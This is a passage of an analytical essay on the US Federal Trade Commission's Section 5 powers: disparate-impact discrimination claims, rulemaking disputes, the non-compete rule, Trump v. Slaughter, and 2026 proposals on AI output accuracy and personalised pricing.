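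The case is simpler under existing disparate-impact law. Housing and credit laws don't apply to song recommendations, and employment law normally wouldn't apply to an artist whom the service doesn't employ. But if Congress extended the three-step housing test to music, female artists might have a stronger case than the FTC would under Section 5. They could show a disparity, the service would say it was predicting listeners' tastes, and the artists could then offer a fairer algorithm that predicted those tastes equally well.

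So the example doesn't show that Section 5 would be harsher than ordinary disparate-impact law. It better supports Phillips's point about settings, because Congress has decided that discrimination in housing, jobs and credit is serious enough to prohibit but hasn't decided that about playlists. It also supports his complaint about uncertainty, because a music service would need a lawyer to work through all of this before knowing whether it was safe from liability.

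### Has a court ruled on the theory?

No court had ruled on the Section 5 theory by August 2026, because every company the FTC used it against had settled. The closest decision concerned the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), whose statute defines "unfair" in almost the same words as Section 5. In March 2022 the CFPB announced that it would examine financial companies for discrimination as a kind of unfairness. Business groups sued, and in September 2023 a federal judge in Texas ruled against the agency, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*.

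The judge relied partly on the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for certain novel and far-reaching claims of power. The judge also noted that the CFPB's unfairness provision did not mention discrimination, protected classes or disparate impact, and that Congress had separately given the agency ECOA to enforce. The same is true of the FTC. The decision does not bind the FTC, but it suggests that Phillips's reading would have had a good chance in court. No appeals court ruled on the case, because the CFPB, under new leadership, agreed to drop its appeal in April 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

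### Coulter and Asbury

Khan's FTC kept using the theory. It filed two more complaints alleging unfair discrimination, in October 2023 and January 2024, when its only commissioners were three Democrats. Two Republicans had joined the commission by August 2024, when it charged the Arizona dealership group Coulter. The FTC alleged that Coulter's Latino customers had paid nearly $1,200 more in interest and add-on charges than similar white customers.

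Both Republican commissioners opposed the Section 5 count. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, adopted Phillips's reasons and added that the theory would mean Congress passed the broadest antidiscrimination law in American history in 1938 and no one noticed until 2022. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting and Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, called Phillips's dissent "cogent" and cited the Texas decision.

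Witte (2024), writing for the Consumer Federation of America in *The FTC's Unanimously Divided Approach to Car Dealer Discrimination*, denied that the theory that discrimination can be an unfair practice was new. She pointed out that other agencies, including the Department of Transportation, had used similar powers against discrimination for years. That makes the theory less surprising, but it doesn't show that Congress gave the FTC the same power.

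The day after the Coulter settlement, the FTC charged another dealership group, Asbury, with nearly identical discrimination under ECOA, but left out the Section 5 count. Asbury intended to fight the case, and Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, concluded that the majority did not want a court to examine its theory. He also worried that the FTC would cite its own settlements as precedents, although companies often settle to avoid legal costs. His suspicion is reasonable, but a more innocent explanation is that the FTC had little reason to risk the count in court if Phillips was right that it added nothing.

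### The 2026 policy statement

On 7 August 2026 Ferguson's FTC voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims under any law. It also gave up all discrimination claims under Section 5, even those alleging intentional discrimination. The FTC cited Phillips repeatedly in its policy statement and wrote that he had "persuasively explained" why the unfairness theory was wrong. It repeated his arguments about protected classes, settings, business necessity and confusing a practice with its effect.

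The FTC also agreed to change compliance obligations in its settlements with Napleton, Passport and an individual formerly associated with Coulter. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reported that the agency will no longer monitor or enforce those settlements, but the companies can't challenge penalties they have already paid.

In 2026, the FTC took a narrower view of credit discrimination law than Phillips had. He had "no quarrel" with the ECOA count in Passport, which relied on disparate impact, but the 2026 commissioners concluded that ECOA bans only intentional discrimination. They would therefore have rejected both that count and the one Phillips opposed.

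Their argument again relies on *Inclusive Communities*. The Fair Housing Act prohibits acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, a phrase that describes a result. ECOA makes it illegal to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other characteristics, and the FTC read this wording as requiring intent.

Khan and colleagues had defended the older reading in Coulter. They wrote that every court to face the issue had accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA. They also noted that ECOA makes an exception for some credit programmes for economically disadvantaged people. Being poor is not a protected characteristic, so they thought the exception made sense only if a neutral policy could otherwise break the law. Ferguson answered that the exception protects programmes that deliberately favour certain groups, and that none of those courts had applied the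 *Inclusive Communities* test to ECOA.

Neither side has a decisive answer. Khan had more court decisions on her side, but Ferguson was right that they had not settled this question. A 1976 Senate report also supports Khan, because it said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The FTC gave the report little weight because Congress had written ECOA's basic ban two years earlier. The National Consumer Law Center argued in comments to the CFPB (NCLC 2025) that ECOA's text, history and purpose all support disparate-impact claims. The CFPB nevertheless adopted the narrower reading in a rule that took effect in July 2026, and opponents have challenged it in court.

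The 2026 commissioners also made a moral and constitutional argument that Phillips's dissent did not. Following an executive order from President Trump, they called disparate-impact liability "pernicious" because, in their view, it pushes businesses to balance outcomes by race. Phillips had written that the country was "better off" because Congress had identified areas where discrimination must stop, and he objected to the FTC making that choice for itself.

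### Bias without intent

Critics of the new policy argue that it will not address most algorithmic discrimination. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* points out that most models are not designed to discriminate but reflect their data and their makers' choices. The health-care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs is an example.

The FTC answered that judges are experienced at finding hidden motives behind neutral excuses. That experience would help against a lender who chose postcodes to exclude Black applicants, but not against one who used them to predict repayment and never checked which applicants this disadvantaged.

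The FTC's concern about racial balancing is partly justified, because a company that fears a lawsuit over unequal results may adjust the results until they look equal. But the agency overstated the problem when it wrote that balancing was the only reliable protection. The makers of the health-care algorithm reduced its bias by improving what it measured, without setting quotas.

The agency's criticism of the statistics was more convincing. Car lenders generally don't record race, so investigators often estimate it from a customer's surname and neighbourhood, and these estimates can be wrong for many individuals. Holyoak also pointed out that a dealer may have no practical way to discover the disparity for which the FTC later holds it liable. Slaughter had proposed to address part of this problem by encouraging lenders to record race and test their own lending for disparities.

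Whether the FTC pursues a discrimination charge can depend on evidence of intent, as it did in the Asbury case. The FTC had alleged that the company charged Black customers nearly $300 more than white customers for the same add-ons. In July 2025 the agency dropped the discrimination charge because it had no evidence of disparate treatment and could have continued only with a disparate-impact claim.

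## How far can the FTC go without a new law from Congress?

Khan's first major dispute with Phillips as chair was over the competition half of Section 5, which bans unfair methods of competition. On 1 July 2021, two weeks after she took office, the FTC withdrew a policy that had limited how it would use that ban. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the agency had adopted the policy by 4–1 in 2015 and revoked it by 3–2. Before 2015, it had declined for years to explain how it understood "unfair methods of competition". On the day of the withdrawal, the majority of Khan, Slaughter and Rohit Chopra also changed the FTC's procedure for writing consumer protection rules. Phillips and Christine Wilson, the two Republicans, opposed both changes.

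### The 2015 principles

The 2015 policy covered cases in which the FTC relied on Section 5 alone, without alleging a violation of the main antitrust laws, the Sherman and Clayton Acts. It had three principles:

1. The FTC would aim to promote consumer welfare, which includes quality, variety and innovation as well as price.
2. It would weigh likely harm to competition against business justifications, much as courts do under a test called the rule of reason.
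3. It would be less likely to use Section 5 alone if the Sherman or Clayton Act could deal with the harm.

The majority thought these principles gave up power that Congress had meant the FTC to use. Phillips and Wilson (2021), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson*, quoted the majority as objecting to "tethering" Section 5 to the other antitrust laws and calling the rule of reason "unwieldy". The majority also criticised the policy for assuming that the FTC would proceed case by case, because they wanted to consider writing rules.

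Both sides agreed that Section 5 goes further than the Sherman and Clayton Acts. For example, if a company invites a competitor to raise prices together and the competitor refuses, there is usually no Sherman Act violation because there is no agreement. The FTC can still charge the company under Section 5, and the 2015 policy preserved that power. Pricing software could create a similar gap if it brought competitors' prices into line without an agreement. Phillips and Wilson wrote that the majority had failed to answer the real question of "how far beyond" the other laws Section 5 reaches.

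They objected that the majority had withdrawn its guidance without replacing it, so businesses could not tell what the FTC would challenge next. They also thought Congress had never meant to give so much power to "a bare majority of unelected individuals". If the FTC stopped weighing business justifications, it might condemn a lower price or a better product that hurt nobody except competitors.

The history Phillips and Wilson cited supports them only in part. In 1914 one senator warned that the bill would replace government by law with "the government of a board of five men". But Congress left "unfair" undefined, and the senator's warning suggests that he, too, read the word broadly. Better evidence for their view comes from Senator Cummins, who defended the bill by assuring his colleagues that no sensible person thought merely underselling a rival was unfair.

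Finally, they had "serious doubts" that the FTC could write competition rules at all. The detailed procedure in Section 18 applies only to unfair or deceptive practices. Supporters of competition rules relied instead on Section 6(g) of the Act, which briefly grants a general power to make rules, and on a 1973 appeals court decision that upheld its use. Phillips had already discussed the problem in January 2020, at an FTC workshop on non-compete clauses, which stop workers from leaving to join a competitor.

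### Changes to the rulemaking procedure

The FTC had a firmer legal basis for consumer protection rules, but Section 18 made them slow to write. The majority said its changes would "streamline" the process. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Christine S. Wilson and Noah Joshua Phillips* (2021) predicted that the changes would lead to more rules but not better ones.

Under the old procedure, the FTC's chief administrative law judge chose the presiding officer, who runs the hearing on a proposed rule and makes recommendations. The majority gave that choice to the chair. It also let the commissioners decide which issues the hearing would cover and who could testify or cross-examine witnesses. The agency's staff no longer had to publish a report analysing the evidence and recommending a final text, so the public lost its chance to comment on that report.

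Wilson and Phillips feared that a chair who wanted a rule would pick a sympathetic presiding officer, and that the majority would keep inconvenient questions off the agenda. They noted that in the 1970s critics had seen presiding officers as puppets of the FTC's management, and that Congress had responded by making the officers more independent. By 2021, knowingly violating a rule could cost a business up to $43,792 a day.

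These are reasonable concerns, but the changes left most of Congress's safeguards in place. The FTC still had to show that a practice was prevalent, hold a hearing and defend the rule in court. As Wilson and Phillips themselves pointed out, judges could strike down a rule if limits on cross-examination had kept important facts out of the record. The decision to drop the staff report is harder to defend. Wilson and Phillips estimated that the report should take no longer to write than the recommendation staff prepare for the commissioners anyway.

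### The commercial surveillance notice

In August 2022 the FTC took the first formal step towards a rule on personal data and algorithms. It voted 3–2 to publish the commercial surveillance notice, with Phillips and Wilson opposed, according to Sidley's *FTC ANPR Notice Explores Wide Ranging Topics for Privacy and Cybersecurity Rulemaking* (2022). Phillips announced the following Monday that he would leave the agency.

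In its *Commercial Surveillance and Data Security ANPR*, the FTC asked the public 95 questions, twelve of them about automated decisions. It asked how common algorithmic errors were, whether they were inevitable, and whether companies trusted their systems too much. It also asked whether a rule should require companies to certify that their systems met accuracy standards, and who should set those standards. Other questions covered who benefited from automated decisions and whether the alternatives would make fewer mistakes.

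Another eight questions were about discrimination. The FTC asked how to measure it, how to deal with data that stand in for race or sex, and whether to restrict any system that produced discriminatory results, regardless of how it worked. It also asked whether Section 5's unfairness test allowed such rules. Other questions covered data minimisation, which Slaughter favoured, and whether a rule should name algorithmic disgorgement as a possible penalty.

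Two details are relevant to Phillips's later objections in the Passport case. Section 5 lists no protected groups, and the FTC asked whether it should consider groups that existing law does not protect, such as homeless people and residents of rural areas. The agency also defined "consumer" to include businesses and workers, as it had in earlier cases. This definition would strengthen the case for the female musicians in Phillips's Spotify example.

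But the FTC was only asking questions and had not concluded that it could protect rural residents from algorithms. It said the answers might only help it choose cases or help Congress write a law.

### Was a privacy rule a major question?

Wilson had earlier been open to a privacy rule because Congress had failed to act, but by August 2022 she thought Congress was finally making progress. The month before, a House committee had approved a broad privacy bill 53–2, and she worried that the notice would give opponents an excuse to abandon it. She also objected that the FTC was asking about practices it had never shown to be illegal, under a procedure with weaker safeguards. Phillips also wanted to leave the matter to Congress. The bill never reached a vote of the full House.

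In her statement on the notice, Slaughter argued that a rule cannot make legal conduct illegal, because the FTC may write rules only against prevalent practices that are already unfair or deceptive. This is true in principle, but the commissioners are the first to decide what is already unfair. When they wrote the notice, no court had agreed that discrimination was an unfair practice, so a rule against it would have seemed to many businesses like a new law.

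Slaughter also rejected the objection that the data industry was too large for the FTC to regulate, arguing that an industry's size does not reduce the agency's authority over it. Otherwise, a harmful practice could become exempt from the law once it was common, which would make no sense under a statute that requires the FTC to show that a practice is prevalent before regulating it.

However, the scale of a rule does matter under the major questions doctrine. Six weeks before the notice, the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authorisation from Congress to make power companies shift from coal to other sources. The justices were suspicious because the agency had found a power of great economic importance in a little-used part of an old law, and because Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar programme.

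Slaughter denied that the doctrine applied to the FTC's notice. The best argument for her view is that Congress expressly gave the agency power to write rules against unfair or deceptive practices and set out the procedure in detail. But Congress had debated privacy bills for years without passing one, which is the best argument against her view.

How far the FTC could have gone without a new law would probably have depended on the rule. The FTC had brought data security cases for about two decades, with Phillips's support, so a rule requiring reasonable security would have been fairly safe in court. A rule against discriminatory algorithms in every industry would have been much more vulnerable, because the FTC would have been relying on general statutory language, and Congress had always used specific language to prohibit discrimination.

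No court had to decide. Khan's FTC collected comments but had not proposed a rule when she left in January 2025.

### The non-compete rule

Khan's majority went further with its competition powers. In November 2022, a month after Phillips left, it replaced the 2015 principles with a policy statement. Under it, a method of competition is unfair if it is coercive, exploitative, deceptive or similarly abusive, and tends to harm competitive conditions. The clearer the abuse, the less evidence of harm the FTC needs. Khan said the policy would show businesses how the agency identified violations, which partly answered the complaint that she had offered no guidance. Wilson dissented because she thought words such as "exploitative" would let the commissioners condemn almost anything they disliked.

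In April 2024 the FTC voted 3–2 to ban nearly all non-compete clauses, relying on its claimed power to write competition rules. It estimated that these clauses bound about 30 million workers. That August a federal judge in Texas, Ada Brown, set the rule aside nationwide. She held that Section 6(g) lets the FTC make rules about its own procedures but not rules that bind businesses. She also found that the agency had not justified such a broad ban.

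Judges disagreed about whether the FTC could issue the rule. One in Pennsylvania had found that it probably could. Another, in Florida, thought the FTC could write some competition rules but that this one probably failed under the major questions doctrine, partly because of its enormous economic effect. The Florida ruling is the most useful guide to what might have happened to a broad privacy rule, though the comparison is imperfect because Section 18 gives the FTC much clearer authority than Section 6(g).

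In September 2025 Ferguson's FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals and accept Brown's decision, so no appeals court settled the matter. Slaughter, whom a court had briefly returned to office, cast the vote against. The agency said it would challenge non-compete clauses case by case, as Phillips had preferred, and had just used Section 5 to sue a pet cremation company over them.

But cases have become less useful for recovering money. The *AMG* decision left the FTC with a slower route that starts in its own administrative court. In 2026 a federal appeals court held in a case against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, that the agency cannot use that court for deceptive advertising claims. The American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteur’s Report “The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter”* (2026) records the view of Monica Vaca, a former FTC official, that the agency is now "boxed in". To get money for consumers,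 she said, it must generally enforce an existing rule or work with a state. This strengthens Slaughter's practical case for rules, but it doesn't give the FTC more authority to write them.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Phillips and Wilson had warned about the power of a bare majority of commissioners. In March 2025 President Trump showed that he could choose that majority by firing Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. The FTC Act allowed a President to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Both sued, and Bedoya later withdrew to look for other work.

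On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President. The majority held that the FTC uses this power when it writes rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the President must be able to dismiss its leaders at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from such dismissal. The dissenters replied that the Constitution says nothing specific about removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

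The ruling changed who can control the interpretation of Section 5, though its text stayed the same. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if they had not been independent of the President. Congress could now take back some of those powers, or require a larger majority of commissioners for important decisions. Gorsuch doubted that this would be easy, because a President would probably veto a bill that reduced presidential power.

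One could argue that the ruling partly addresses Phillips and Wilson's objections, since commissioners now answer to an elected President. But it strengthens their complaint about predictability. Commissioners serve staggered terms, so a President used to inherit some members from the other party. A new President can now dismiss them immediately and change the agency's view of what is unfair.

Slaughter said at the conference that protection from removal had also encouraged commissioners to compromise and to publish dissents, which helped courts and the public understand the issues. Maureen Ohlhausen, a Republican former acting chair, credited these benefits more to the agency's customs. She thought some of those customs had begun to break down under President Biden, and complained about the FTC's "on-again, off-again" policies on competition. She proposed that Congress write more specific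 laws, such as the one that protects children's data online.

### The 2026 proposal on AI outputs

Two days after the ruling, Ferguson's FTC proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems, based on the ordinary law of deception. It argues that consumers expect an AI system to give truthful answers or to pursue the goals they set for it, so a company that secretly steers the system towards a different goal, such as promoting an ideology, may mislead them about something that matters. The company could avoid the charge with a disclaimer. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the disclaimer would have to be more prominent the further the system departed from what users expected.

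Any of the commissioners would probably have accepted some applications of the proposal, such as treating a shopping assistant as deceptive if it claimed to find the best product but secretly favoured companies that paid for the recommendation. But the FTC also aimed the proposal at state laws. It said that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appeared to "coerce" companies into altering their systems' outputs, and that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. The Colorado legislature had written the act to prevent algorithmic discrimination and has since revised it.

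This nearly reverses the joint statement of 2023, in which Khan and other officials warned that AI with discriminatory effects might violate the FTC Act. In 2026 the FTC warned that a company might violate the same Act by changing its AI to comply with a state law against those effects. The two positions don't always conflict. The correction to the health-care algorithm, for example, made it both fairer and more accurate. But if a lender had to give up some accuracy to reduce a racial gap, Khan's FTC could have pressed it to make the change, while Ferguson's FTC could have pressed it not to, or at least to disclose the change.

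Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, compared the proposal to the children's advertising rule of the 1970s and pointed out that the FTC had not identified one false advertisement or deceived consumer. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, joined two other organisations in asking the agency to withdraw the proposal. They argued that the proposal exceeded Section 5, that the FTC could not override state laws without Congress, and that the First Amendment does not let the government judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. Phillips had similarly argued for leaving large policy choices to Congress, although he was opposing federal regulation and these groups were defending state regulation of AI.

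In the FTC's defence, Frankfurt Kurnit noted that a policy statement creates no new legal duties and that the agency was applying a test it had used for decades. But Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* observed that the FTC was extending that test from what companies say about their products to how they design their models. A company could still ask a court to reject the FTC's theory, but the threat of an investigation may be enough to make it change a design.

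The proposal is good evidence for the warning about open-ended discretion. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to write it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The Supreme Court's ruling came later, so it did not cause the proposal, but it removed the commissioners' legal protection if they refused. That protection had mattered before. A former FTC official recalled at the August conference that Joseph Simons, chairman in Trump's first term, had turned down a White House request to investigate political speech.

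Even so, the limits Phillips wanted would not have prevented this proposal. He was mainly concerned with unfairness and competition, while the 2026 FTC relied on its authority over deception, which a narrower unfairness test would not have limited.

### The 2026 proposal on personalised pricing

The FTC was more cautious about personalised pricing, in which a company uses personal data to estimate how much each customer will pay. In a proposed policy statement of 19 August 2026, the agency conceded that Congress had not let it ban the practice "in all circumstances", as InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) noted. It said companies should instead clearly disclose that a price is personalised, and on what basis, if customers would reasonably expect everyone to pay the same. Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized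 pricing* (2026) described disclosure as the proposal's core message.

In FTC examples listed by Willkie (2026), a hotel might charge more to a traveller attending a funeral, or a food delivery company might charge more to someone whose data suggested they could not easily leave home. These fit the unfairness test fairly well, because the customer loses money and cannot easily avoid a loss they don't know about. The company could argue that personalised prices give other customers discounts, as ZipRecruiter's did, but it would be harder to explain why it needed to hide the personalisation.

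This proposal also had support across party lines. Alston & Bird (2026) traced it to a study of "surveillance pricing" that the FTC voted 5–0 to begin in 2024, under Khan. Ferguson has criticised the term, much as Phillips criticised "commercial surveillance", but kept working on the problem. The proposal is therefore weaker evidence that Section 5 means whatever the current majority wants.

Disclosure does not answer Khan and Slaughter's objection to notice and consent. It would help a traveller choose another hotel, but it would do less for someone who depends on the only delivery service in the area. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) also urged the agency to limit harmful uses of personal data in pricing. To do that under Section 5, the FTC would have to show that a personalised price can be unfair even when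 the customer knows about it.
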